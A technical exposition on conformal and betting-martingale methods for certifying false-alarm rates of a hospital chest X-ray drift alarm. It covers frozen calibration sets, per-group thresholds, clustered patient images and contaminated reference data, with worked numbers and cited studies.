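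A gambler then starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each image, the gambler chooses a payoff function that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The wealth is multiplied by the payoff at the observed p-value. One possible choice is

f(p) = 1 / (2√p),

which increases the wealth when p is below 0.25 and reduces it otherwise. Five images might go as follows.

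| Image | p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 4.88 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5 | 24.4 |

For α = 5%, the drift alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/α, or 20, which happens at the fifth image.

By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the gambler's average wealth at any later date is still 1. If more than 5% of ordinary streams had reached 20 by then, they alone would push the average above 1. This holds for every date, so the hospital can check the wealth after each image without deciding in advance how long to monitor.

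The payoff function affects only how fast the wealth grows after a change. Aggressive bets lose nearly all the wealth over a long run of ordinary images. With the payoff above, one day of 200 ordinary images typically reduces the wealth to about 10⁻¹⁷, and if a change came on the second day, the wealth would first have to recover from that loss. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the detection delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

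They solve this by adding a new gambler before every image. The guarantee depends on how much money each gambler starts with. If the starting amounts add up to at most one unit in total, the gamblers' combined money stays fair and the strict bound holds. If every gambler starts with a full unit, the expected combined total after m ordinary images is m. An alarm that sounds when the total reaches γ then has an ARL of at least γ images, and the probability of a false alarm within the first m images is at most m/γ. With γ set to 73,000, a year of images at the hospital, the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 8.2%.

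In a simulation with the strict bound at 5%, the restarts cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350, with the largest reduction when the change came latest. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that under such a bound the delay must still grow with the logarithm of the quiet period, even if the monitor knows both distributions. Under an ARL guarantee, the delay need not grow this way.

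A conformal martingale tests whether the scores have changed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that it does not in general distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones.

### Why a frozen reference set breaks the proof

If an alarm ranks each image against all earlier ones, images that arrive after a change join the comparison pool and make later images of the same kind look less unusual. Developers therefore often prefer to compare every image with one fixed calibration set. The p-values then share that set's sampling error, as in Fisher's test on a batch, so they are not independent. A betting strategy that exploits this error can accumulate wealth on ordinary data and trigger a false alarm.

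For a frozen set of n calibration images, the average p-value typically differs from one half by about 1/√(12n), which is 0.9 percentage points for n = 999. A gambler who knew the direction of this error and the best stake would typically need about 6n ordinary images to turn one unit into 20. At the hospital, that is 6,000 images, or one month. Using more calibration images delays the problem, but an alarm that relies on the usual proof can still become almost certain to go off eventually.

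Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitors the scores of four classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. One detector runs 50 betting processes at a time on p-values computed against 500 frozen scores. Leong states that there is no proof that individually valid p-values yield a valid martingale when one frozen set is used repeatedly, and reports the false-alarm rate only as a measurement. On 200 streams without drift per classifier, the betting detector gave a false alarm in 0% to 1% of streams. A sliding-window KS test, with a threshold calibrated on simulated quiet streams, gave one in 2.0% to 9.5%.

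The betting detector's low false-alarm rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Leong drew its quiet streams from the same 500 scores that served as the reference. The reference set therefore matched the population perfectly, which ruled out the mismatch that causes the false alarms. The KS result has a different limitation. Its false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on more varied, production-like traffic until Leong recalibrated the threshold.

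### An exact correction for the repeated ranks

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, repair the proof by calculating how the ranks depend on each other. A calibration set of n scores divides the number line into n + 1 gaps. If N of the earlier new images fell into a particular gap, the probability that new image number t falls there is

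(1 + N) / (n + t).

With the ten calibration scores from the beginning, the first ordinary new image scores above all ten with probability 1/11. If it does, the next one also does with probability 2/12, because the first result suggests that the calibration scores missed the upper part of the ordinary range. The probability that three ordinary images in a row score above all ten is 1/11 × 2/12 × 3/13, or 1 in 286. A gambler who treated the images as independent would calculate 1 in 1,331 and greatly overstate the evidence of drift.

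Bets against these corrected probabilities form a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies again. The frozen set can be small. Kuang and Xia calibrated on 20, 30 or 50 clean photographs and then fed in severely corrupted ones. Their method had detected 80% of the shifts after 28, 23 and 20 images respectively, whereas a standard conformal martingale needed 176, 61 and 40. Their basic version bets on scores moving up or down and almost never detected changes that widened the distribution symmetrically. A version that bets on distance from the middle did detect them. Splitting the betting capital between the two versions covers both kinds of change but slows detection slightly.

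The bound is marginal, however, so a hospital with an unlucky calibration set may face a higher chance of a false alarm than α.

### A guarantee for the frozen set in hand

Shaer and colleagues introduced the conditional conformal martingale in 2026, and Liu and colleagues developed it further. Its guarantee holds for the particular calibration set in use. The method starts from the DKW band around the empirical distribution of the calibration scores, which contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. It then subtracts from each bet's return an amount proportional to the stake and the width of the band, so the bets profit only from deviations too large for calibration error to explain.

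If the band is correct, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for that calibration set. Including the chance δ that the band is incorrect, the overall bound is α + (1 − α)δ. With α and δ both at 5%, the bound is 9.75%, so a hospital that wants at most 5% overall could set both to 2.5%.

A monitor can detect changes only if its false-alarm guarantee is allowed to fail for a share δ of calibration sets. Kuang and Xia prove that if a monitor kept its false-alarm probability at or below α for practically every calibration set and every distribution, its chance of an alarm after any change would also be at most α. This is because any given calibration set, however odd, could have come from a population that looks almost exactly like the new stream, and the monitor would have to stay quiet in that case.

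Because the tax absorbs the calibration error, a small reference set mainly slows detection. Liu and colleagues' version restarts at every image and divides one unit of money among the restarts. They tested it on 1,100 simulated quiet streams of 4,500 scores each, with reference sets of 10 to 5,000 scores. Two of these streams produced a false alarm, as did one of 300 streams of 8,500 to 12,400 clean photographs.

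In the test of delay, the monitor received 8,000 clean photographs, equivalent to 40 days at the hospital, followed by severely corrupted ones. The table covers 15 kinds of corruption with ten random seeds each.

| Reference images | Width of the band on each side | Median delay (images) | Not detected within 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 114.5 | 8% |
| 250 | 8.6 points | 71.5 | 5% |
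| 500 | 6.1 points | 62 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 50.5 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 2.1 points | 43.5 | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 500 to 1,000 images. The median doesn't reflect some slow cases. With 100 reference images, the average delay was almost 400 images, even though each missed shift was counted as a delay of only 2,001 images. The earlier conditional martingale, without restarts, needed a median of 388 images with the smallest reference set and 229 with the largest. These were severe corruptions, and a subtle change that moves the average p-value by less than the width of the band may never set off the alarm.

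Endless monitoring cannot fully make up for a small reference set. With a long enough stream, the hospital can estimate the new distribution as precisely as it likes, but it learns nothing more about the old one. For bell-curve scores whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, Kuang and Xia derive an upper limit on the detection rate of any monitor whose average chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most α, whatever the distribution. At α = 5%, the limit is 26% with 100 calibration images and about 93% with 999.

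The choice between the two repairs depends on which guarantee the hospital needs. Kuang and Xia's corrected ranks detect changes faster with very few reference images, but only the taxed bets come with a stated confidence for the hospital's own reference set, as its certificate for single images does. With 1,000 or more reference images, which the hospital collects in a week, the taxed bets look like the better match.

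### Renewing the certificate after an update

Hospitals and manufacturers replace models, scanners and software, and each replacement needs a new calibration set and a new certificate. If certificates are independent and each has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is 64% for 20 certificates and 99.4% for 100. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) proposes a way to keep one overall guarantee through any number of updates.

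The operator must choose each new configuration before drawing fresh calibration data for it. Every attempt at a certificate, even a discarded one, uses up part of a single calibration budget. If the number of updates is unknown, the operator can give attempt r a share of 6/(π²r²), because these shares add up to 1. For an image alarm with a false-alarm budget of 1% and an overall calibration budget of 5%, the first certificate would have a failure probability of 3.0% and the tenth 0.03%. The minimum number of calibration images would rise from 348 for the first certificate to 806 for the tenth, which would take four days to read.

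One betting process then runs through all the updates without being reset. In Dubey and Huo's application, a language model answers questions from retrieved documents and returns a set of possible answers. A miss is a set that lacks the correct answer, and each certificate gives an upper limit b on the miss rate. After each question, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(M − b),

where M is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a stake chosen beforehand. If the true miss rate is at most b, the wealth cannot grow on average. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δₑ, where δₑ is the error budget for betting. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δₑ plus the calibration budget, however many updates the operator makes and whatever prompts them.

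Dubey and Huo replayed stored model scores on a question-answering benchmark with a total error budget of 5%. The alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 replays with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 replays with a benign shift or no shift. In a separate test, they replaced the model with a weaker one. Calibrating the threshold on fresh data kept the average miss rate at 9.9%, just under the 10% target, while reusing the old model's calibration scores gave a rate of 16.4%.

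Their monitor needs the correct answer to every question it bets on. The hospital could use the same formula without labels by setting M to 1 whenever an image sets off the single-image alarm, and to 0 otherwise, with b set to the certified 1%. With λ close to 2, each flagged image would triple the wealth and each unflagged image would reduce it by 2%. If the share of flagged images rose to 3%, the wealth would typically grow from 1 to 20 in about 230 images, a little over a day. After a long quiet period, the wealth would start far below 1, so this version also needs restarts that split one unit of starting wealth. It avoids the frozen-reference problem because it uses only the certified upper limit for one threshold, but it cannot detect a change that doesn't alter the share of flagged images.

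## Does the guarantee hold for each patient group?

Every certificate so far limits the average false-alarm rate over all ordinary images, so one group of patients can still get far more false alarms than others. If a quarter of patients have a false-alarm rate of 20% and the rest have none, the average is 5%, and a certificate with a 5% budget would still be correct. Vovk describes a method that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both can be unhappy with calling 5% the probability of error.

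If a group supplies a share π of the ordinary images, a pooled false-alarm rate of α allows a rate of up to α/π within that group. Suppose ten of the hospital's 200 daily images come from a portable bedside machine. At a pooled rate of 1%, the hospital expects two false alarms a day, and both could fall on those ten images, which is a rate of 20%.

A modest difference in scores can cause such a gap. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, but one tenth of patients score one standard deviation higher on average than the rest, perhaps because the reference set contains few people like them. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate across all patients then has a rate of 5.6% for this group and 0.5% for everyone else, so this group gets more than half of the false alarms.

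*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compared detectors for brain scans. Among healthy people, all the algorithms flagged more normal tissue in older people and rated male brains as more anomalous than female ones. The better algorithms generally had less bias, so improving the score may narrow the gap between groups even without adjusting the threshold. The benchmark counted flagged points within a scan, not alarms on whole scans, so it doesn't show how much alarm rates would differ between groups.

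### Calibration set, group and exact input

A guarantee can be conditional on the calibration set, on a named group or on the exact input. The hospital's 95% confidence is of the first kind, so it limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set but not how unevenly false alarms fall on patients. With a million calibration images, the hospital would know its pooled false-alarm rate almost exactly, but the rate for the higher-scoring tenth would still be 5.6%. A group-conditional guarantee limits the rate separately for each group, such as a scanner or age band, and an input-conditional guarantee would limit it for each image.

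### Why no useful alarm can protect every single image

Suppose an alarm kept the false-alarm probability to at most 1% for every possible ordinary image, in any population, on average over calibration sets. Suppose also that a second population matches the hospital's except that one image in a million is a particular knee X-ray, which is foreign to the hospital's population. The knee X-ray is ordinary in the second population, so the alarm can go off on it there with probability at most 1%.

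But 99.9% of the time, a sample of 999 images from the second population includes no knee X-ray and is indistinguishable from a sample of the hospital's own population. The alarm therefore goes off on the knee X-ray with a probability of at most about 1% in the real hospital too. The same reasoning applies to any other foreign image, so the alarm is no better than chance at detecting them.

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, used this kind of argument for prediction sets. If a set must contain the right answer with probability 1 − α for every exact input, without assumptions about the distribution, it becomes too large to be useful in practice. A predicted range for a number becomes infinitely long. A list of labels must include each possible label, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α. With nine tissue types and α = 10%,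 the list would contain at least 8.1 types on average.

These results apply to inputs whose exact value has no chance of recurring, which is true of practically all X-rays. Assumptions about the distribution can avoid these limits. For example, Lei and Wasserman's own method approaches an input-conditional guarantee as the sample grows if the distribution is smooth enough, but a hospital can't check this smoothness from a finite sample.

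### Groups that nobody has named

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied a weaker guarantee, one that covers every group above a certain size without listing the groups. One way to get it is to lower the limit on the pooled false-alarm rate. If the pooled rate is at most 0.1%, no group that makes up at least 10% of the population can have a rate above 1%. At 95% confidence, this takes 2,995 calibration images instead of 299 and allows an average of only one false alarm every five days.

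Barber and colleagues prove that essentially nothing better is possible for prediction sets. An example shows why for an alarm. Suppose a group contains all the ordinary images that set off the alarm, plus enough other ordinary images to make up 10% of the population. Its false-alarm rate is ten times the pooled rate. No hospital would choose to protect such an arbitrary group, but a guarantee for every large group has to cover it.

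*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) bounds the share of inputs that can have a high error rate. If the average error rate is at most α, at most a share s of inputs can have an error rate above α/s. For example, if the average false-alarm rate is 1%, at most a tenth of patients can have an individual rate above 10%. The bound needs no assumptions, but it doesn't identify which patients have the high rates.

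Colombo also derives a sharper bound from the variance of the error rate across inputs. On a standard set of small photographs with a 5% budget, the estimated variance was 0.007, which would lower the limit for the worst-off tenth from 50% to about 30%. However, the error rate at each point is estimated from only about eight neighbouring images. If the true rate were 5% everywhere, sampling noise alone would produce a variance of about 0.006, so the estimate is poor evidence of how much the true rate differs between inputs.

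### One threshold per group

A useful guarantee is possible if the hospital names its groups in advance, because it can then collect many cases from each. Vovk's method, called Mondrian calibration, ranks a new image only against calibration images from the same group. The ranking argument works within each group, so every group's false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α. For a certificate with stated confidence, the hospital runs the rank procedure separately on each group's images and obtains one threshold per group. If every group's rate is at most α, so is the pooled rate, whatever the mix of patients.

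For all K group certificates to hold together with 95% confidence, each is allowed a failure probability of 5%/K. The same formula as before then gives the minimum number of images per group.

| Groups | Images per group, α = 5% | Images per group, α = 1% | Total for α = 1% | Days of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 | 299 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 72 | 368 | 736 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 90 | 459 | 2,295 | 11.5 |
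| 10 | 104 | 528 | 5,280 | 26.4 |
| 20 | 117 | 597 | 11,940 | 59.7 |

The extra confidence requires few additional images compared with filling ten groups instead of one. The last two columns assume groups of equal size. A group that supplies 2% of the images sends four a day and takes 132 days to reach 528. If the hospital wanted 95% confidence for each group on its own, 299 images per group would be enough, but its confidence that all the certificates hold at once would be lower.

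Group thresholds also reduce detection. With 528 images in each of ten groups, every threshold equals its group's highest score, and the false-alarm rate averages 0.19%. A single threshold set on all 5,280 images would have an average false-alarm rate of about 0.78% and detect more foreign images.

Separate thresholds can reduce detection mainly in the group the hospital meant to protect. In the bell-curve example, suppose foreign images score four standard deviations above the majority's average, with the same spread. The pooled threshold catches 92% of them, whichever group they are filed under. Separate thresholds, each with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, catch 95% of foreign images filed under the majority but only 75% of those filed under the higher-scoring tenth. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) makes a similar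 point about prediction sets, which can have equal coverage in two groups and still be much less informative in one.

### Patients who belong to several groups

Mondrian calibration requires groups that don't overlap, but each patient belongs to several groups at once, by age, sex, site and scanner. A hospital network with four sites, three scanner types, five age bands and two sexes would have 120 groups if it used every combination. At a 1% budget, each group would need 775 images, or 93,000 in total. At 200 images a day, reading them would take 465 days if the groups were equal in size, and longer if they weren't.

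Barber and colleagues' method for overlapping groups needs far fewer images. The network treats the categories as 14 overlapping groups, calculates a threshold for each, and gives each patient the highest threshold among the four groups they belong to. Every patient's threshold is then at least as high as that of each of their groups, so each group's false-alarm rate stays within its certified limit. Each group needs 561 images, and every image counts towards four groups. If each attribute divides the patients evenly, about 2,800 images are enough, and reading them takes two weeks.

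The method gives many patients a higher threshold than they need. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, criticise it as potentially "severely conservative" and hard to compute. The computation is trivial for 14 groups, but the method may still be too conservative. Gibbs and colleagues' alternative improves on a regression that shifts the threshold by a fitted amount for each group a patient belongs to. Its group guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so it can't replace a certificate with stated confidence. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the Mondrian approach to overlapping groups.

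Zhou and Sesia use the data to choose which attribute to protect, and they give a version for outlier alarms. For each new image, the method estimates every group's false-alarm rate and finds the attribute that contains the group with the highest rate. If that rate is significantly above α, the method calculates the p-value only from calibration images that share the new image's value of the attribute. Otherwise it uses the whole calibration set. The method treats the new image like any calibration image when it makes this choice, which keeps the p-value valid on average over calibration sets. This approach saves data but doesn't protect every group, so a hospital that has promised a guarantee for each scanner couldn't rely on it.

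### When a group is too small

Suppose the hospital has 3,000 calibration images, 60 of them from a group that makes up 2% of its patients. If the false-alarm rate across all patients is certified to be at most 1%, this group's rate could still be as high as 50%, because every false alarm could fall within the group. A threshold set above all 60 of the group's own scores limits its rate to 4.9% at 95% confidence. A single threshold above all 3,000 scores would limit the overall rate to about 0.1%, and so the group's rate to about 5%, but it would make the alarm less sensitive for everyone else.

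The hospital can certify the small group at 5%, wait for more images, or merge the group with one that it expects to behave similarly. Merging is reasonable if the hospital names the merged group on the certificate, but the smaller part could still have a much higher rate than the larger. If none of these options is acceptable, the hospital should not certify the group. It should not rely on the pooled 1% guarantee instead, because that guarantee can hold even when the small group's rate is 50%.

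The hospital also has to decide what the alarm does in a group without a certificate. When there are too few cases, conformal methods usually set an infinite threshold, so the alarm never goes off. This satisfies any false-alarm budget but leaves those patients without a working alarm. In a triage system, an infinite threshold can instead send every patient to a doctor.

### Lung-cancer triage

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that predicts whether a patient with non-small-cell lung cancer will die within two years. The system produces a list of plausible outcomes for each patient, which should contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. If the list contains only survival, the system releases the patient without human review. The dangerous error is to release a patient who dies within the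 two years.

Let π be the share of patients who die and C the coverage among them. Even if the list is correct for every survivor, overall coverage is at most πC + (1 − π). Since overall coverage must be at least 1 − α,

C ≥ max(0, 1 − α/π).

The error rate among patients who die can therefore be as high as α/π, the same limit as for a group with a pooled alarm. With π = 22.8% and α = 10%, that limit is 44%, so the guarantee covers only 56% of these patients.

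Li and colleagues trained two models on 420 patients, about 60% of whom died within two years, and tested them on 123 patients from another collection, 28 of whom died. They randomly split these 123 patients 200 times, each time using 31 to adjust the predicted risks to the lower death rate, 31 to calibrate and 61 to test.

| Model and rule | Sent to human review | Share of patients who died that the system released |
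|---|---|---|
| Clinical data, pooled, unadjusted | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical data, pooled, adjusted | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical data, class-wise | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Image features, pooled, adjusted | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Image features, class-wise | 98.0% | 1.9% |

With the clinical model, the adjustment more than halved the review workload and lowered overall coverage only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But coverage among the patients who died fell from 100% to 61%, a drop that workload and overall coverage alone would not reveal.

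The class-wise rule is Mondrian calibration with the two outcomes as groups. It prevented most of the dangerous releases by sending nearly everyone to review. If the calibration set contains n deaths, the rule has no finite threshold for death when

n ≤ ⌈1/α⌉ − 2,

where the brackets mean rounding up. At α = 10% this happens with eight deaths or fewer. Every list then includes death, and the system can release nobody. A random set of 31 calibration patients has a 77% chance of containing so few.

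Li and colleagues attribute the high review rate to this scarcity. When they calibrated on 61 patients, the chance of having too few deaths dropped to 1%, but the rule still sent 85% of patients to review. This is partly because, with 9 to 18 deaths, the threshold still depends on the single most unusual one. Weak prediction probably contributes too, since the clinical model ranks a patient who died above one who survived only 69% of the time.

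The class-wise guarantee is also only an average over calibration sets. A 10% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 29 cases, but the whole test collection contained 28 deaths. Only 123 of the 211 patients had complete records, and every split reused those 123. The percentages in the table may therefore not carry over to other hospitals, although the bound on coverage holds anywhere.

### What separate certificates cost

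A group can also consist of the patients on whom a system acts. Jin, Moon and Zitnik tested this in *Act or Defer* (2026) by predicting a gene mutation from images of brain tumours. With a 5% error limit, standard conformal prediction was wrong for 9.6% of the patients it selected as having the mutation. A method that controls errors among the selected patients reduced this to 4.6%.

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, measured the downside of separate certificates. They compressed eleven language models, which then accepted or rejected findings and answers extracted from patient summaries. A certificate limits how often a compressed model's decision differs from the full model's, here to 5% with 90% confidence. When the compressed model's preference for one answer is too weak, the full model decides.

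The pooled certificates worked overall, with observed disagreement of at most 3.9% on new decisions. But OpenBioLLM-70B accepted over 90% of the time, and disagreement among its rejections was 17.4%. Across the eleven models, disagreement exceeded 5% in six sets of acceptances or rejections.

Lazem and Teahan then certified acceptances and rejections separately, splitting the failure probability between them. For three models, no threshold for rejections passed, so the full model handled all their rejections. Two of the three had too few rejections to pass. With 50 candidate thresholds in each of two classes, each test is allowed a failure probability of only 0.1% and needs at least 135 decisions, but OpenBioLLM-70B had about 85 rejections in its calibration set. The third model had enough rejections but disagreed with the full model too often.

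Using separate certificates instead of pooled ones changed the average running cost by between −0.8 and +7.9 percentage points of the full model's cost, with a median of +2.3. These estimates reuse the calibration data to choose candidate thresholds. A fully valid version raised the cost of the most expensive model from 40.2% to 48.4%. In return, the separate certificates remained valid when Lazem and Teahan changed the mix of acceptances and rejections, but the pooled ones could exceed their target.

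The overhead was low because the full model could easily take over a rare type of decision. In lung-cancer triage, the fallback was a doctor, and the class-wise rule sent almost every patient to one. For the X-ray alarm, the fallback is someone who looks at the image before the model processes it. If only four images a day come from the uncertified group, hospital staff can check them all.

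## Which calibration data make the certificate valid, and when does it lapse?

The rank procedure, whether applied to all patients or to one group, treats the calibration scores as independent draws from the population the alarm will monitor, and it counts one possible alarm per draw. A hospital archive doesn't fit this description because it holds several images of many patients, includes a few images that don't belong there, and has none from scanners the hospital hasn't bought yet.

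### Alarms per image and per patient

A false-alarm rate per image doesn't determine the rate per patient. Suppose a patient has ten ordinary images, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the images are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 5%, if all ten images always give the same result, to 50%, if no patient ever sets off more than one alarm.

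*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the general form of these bounds to alarms on language-model agents, where an alarm can have many chances to go off during one task. With n chances and a rate of p for each, the rate per task is between p and the smaller of np and 1. For the chest X-ray alarm, a 1% false-alarm rate per image means that between 1% and 4% of patients with four images will have at least one false alarm.

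A hospital that handles alarms patient by patient can certify the rate per patient directly by running the rank procedure on each patient's highest score. A 1% budget at 95% confidence then requires 299 patients. If each patient has ten images, the hospital could instead certify a rate of 0.1% per image, which requires 2,995 independent images, almost exactly the number that 299 patients supply. Both methods set the threshold at the highest score in the set, but only the per-patient method remains valid when a patient's images resemble each other. That method assumes that future patients have about as many images as the calibration patients did. If a new protocol doubles the number of images per examination, the rate per patient can rise even though the individual images look no different.

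### One thousand images of 250 patients

Suppose the calibration set holds 1,000 images, four from each of 250 patients. A pacemaker or a strongly curved spine can raise all four of a patient's scores, so unusual images enter the set in groups or not at all. This makes the set more likely than 1,000 independent images to miss the upper end of the range of ordinary scores.

The simplest remedy is to pick one image per patient at random. This leaves 250 independent cases, fewer than the 299 needed for a 1% budget. With the threshold at the highest of the 250 scores, the hospital could certify 1% with 92% confidence, or 1.2% with 95% confidence.

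Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, followed this rule for an alarm on driving videos by taking one short window from each of 13 calibration recordings. They repeated the draw 20 times and combined the 20 p-values with Fisher's method, which assumes independence. But the p-values aren't independent, because all 20 are computed from the same new input and the same 13 recordings, so the claimed bound on false alarms doesn't follow.

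Picking one image per patient also changes what the rate measures, because every patient now counts equally. Suppose a tenth of patients supply half of all images and have a false-alarm rate of 3%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%. The rate for a random image of a random patient is 0.75%, but 1.75% of all ordinary images set off the alarm. A hospital with many repeat X-rays from intensive care should expect such a difference, and it should state on the certificate which rate it certified.

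Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) show in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* how to use all the images instead of discarding three quarters of them. With K calibration patients, each patient receives a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among that patient's images. The method assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1), which represents the new patient, to an infinitely high score. The threshold is the lowest score with at most a share α of the total weight above it. If patients are exchangeable, and so are the images of each patient, the first image of a new patient sets off a false alarm with probability at most α.

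This guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and its precision depends on the number of patients. A 1% budget requires at least 99 patients, however many images each patient has. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives essentially the same minimum for a related method that repeatedly draws one case per group and averages the p-values.

The additional images do make the result more stable. In one simulation, Lee and colleagues calibrated prediction intervals on 50 groups of five cases, with a coverage target of 80%. Coverage averaged 80% to 81% whether they used one case per group or all five, but its standard deviation across trials was about 5.6 percentage points with one case and 3.1 with all five. A hospital that needs a stated confidence for its own threshold still has to use one case per patient.

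### The design effect

Survey statisticians correct for clustering with the design effect. For m cases per cluster it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where the intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if cases in a cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* uses the formula to show how much larger a clustered study has to be. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With four images per patient, 1,000 images count as 625 if ρ is 0.2 and as 250 if ρ is 1. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit: as the cases within clusters become more alike, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters.

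Patients rarely have the same number of images. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the average cluster size for m if sizes vary little, and the largest size as the cautious choice. If the patient with the most images has 20 and ρ is 0.2, using the largest size reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 images to 208.

The formula is only an approximation for a certificate, because the design effect, as *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it, is a ratio of variances. A certificate depends on the chance that too few calibration images come from the top 1% of the population, and the variance doesn't determine that chance. Suppose that for half of all patients the four images always fall on the same side of the top-1% boundary, while for the other half they are independent. Then ρ is 0.5,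 and the formula gives an effective sample size of 400. But the chance that none of the 1,000 images comes from the top 1% is the same as for 622 independent images.

The formula is conservative in this example, but a wrong value of ρ is the greater danger. The relevant correlation is between threshold crossings, not scores, and 1,000 images contain only about ten crossings from which to estimate it. If the value used is too low, the certificate's actual confidence is lower than its stated confidence. The design effect is useful for planning how many images to collect, but the certificate should be based on independent cases.

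### Images that don't belong in the calibration set

Calibration images must not have been used to train the model or tune the score. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 999 calibration images were also training images, and their scores are all far below the threshold. The threshold, which is the fifth-highest of the 999 scores, is then just the fifth-highest of the other 799. This raises the share of calibration sets with a true false-alarm rate above 1% from 2.9% to about 10%. Similarly, if developers choose a network layer because it gives the calibration images low scores, those scores understate the scores of future images.

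The separation has to be by patient, because an earlier X-ray in the training set can make a patient's later ones look familiar. Training and test sets in benchmarks can also overlap unnoticed. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in one official test set also occurred in the training set, and therefore did not claim that results on the full test set showed transfer to new data.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a sound procedure for aviation systems. They reserve the calibration set before removing near-duplicates from the remaining data, and keep the calibration records at the same frequency as in operation. A hospital that deletes blurred or badly positioned images from its calibration set, but still sends such images to the model, will set its threshold too low.

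Archives also contain foreign images, such as lateral views filed as frontal ones. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out what they do to the marginal guarantee. With n₀ ordinary and n₁ foreign images in the calibration set, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) · (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of the foreign calibration images that score at or below the threshold. Foreign images usually score high, so F is small and the bound is below α. The alarm is then stricter than intended and misses more. If F is greater than 1 − α, the bound is above α and false alarms can exceed the budget. This could happen with blank or heavily cropped images that the score rates as very typical.

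*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) makes a similar argument. If foreign cases tend to score higher than ordinary ones across the whole range, replacing some ordinary calibration cases with foreign ones can only raise the sorted scores, and therefore the threshold. For the same reason, a certificate with stated confidence stays valid. This reasoning fails if an adversary chose the foreign cases, if they score low, or if they were also used to train the score.

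Bashari and colleagues compared several ways of cleaning a calibration set at a 1% budget. The ordinary images were small photographs in ten classes, and the foreign ones came from six other collections. The table shows averages over the six collections, with detection measured relative to using the uncleaned set.

| Treatment of the calibration set | False-alarm rate with 1%, 3% and 5% foreign images | Relative detection rate |
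|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Delete the highest scores without looking | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest, delete the foreign ones | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| Delete every foreign image (needs all labels) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |
| Check 50 random images, use only the ordinary ones | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0, 0, 0 |

Deleting the highest scores without checking the images also removes ordinary images that happen to score high. This raises the detection rate but pushes false alarms over the budget. The last method never raises an alarm because 50 calibration images can't produce a p-value as low as 1%. Checking the 50 highest scores works nearly as well as removing every foreign image, but its proof gives only an approximate limit on the false-alarm rate, averaged over calibration sets. The proof also requires checking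 at most α(n + 1) images, so 50 checks at α = 1% need at least 4,999 calibration images.

The hospital can get an exact certificate with even less labelling. Someone reviews the 999 images from the highest score down, skips the foreign ones, and stops at the fifth ordinary one. Its score is the fifth-highest among the ordinary images, regardless of how many foreign images remain lower down. In the earlier table, this rank qualifies with at least 913 ordinary images, so the certificate holds as long as no more than 86 of the 999 are foreign. The reviewer must judge whether each image belongs to the intended population, not whether it looks odd.

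### Why more images don't protect against change

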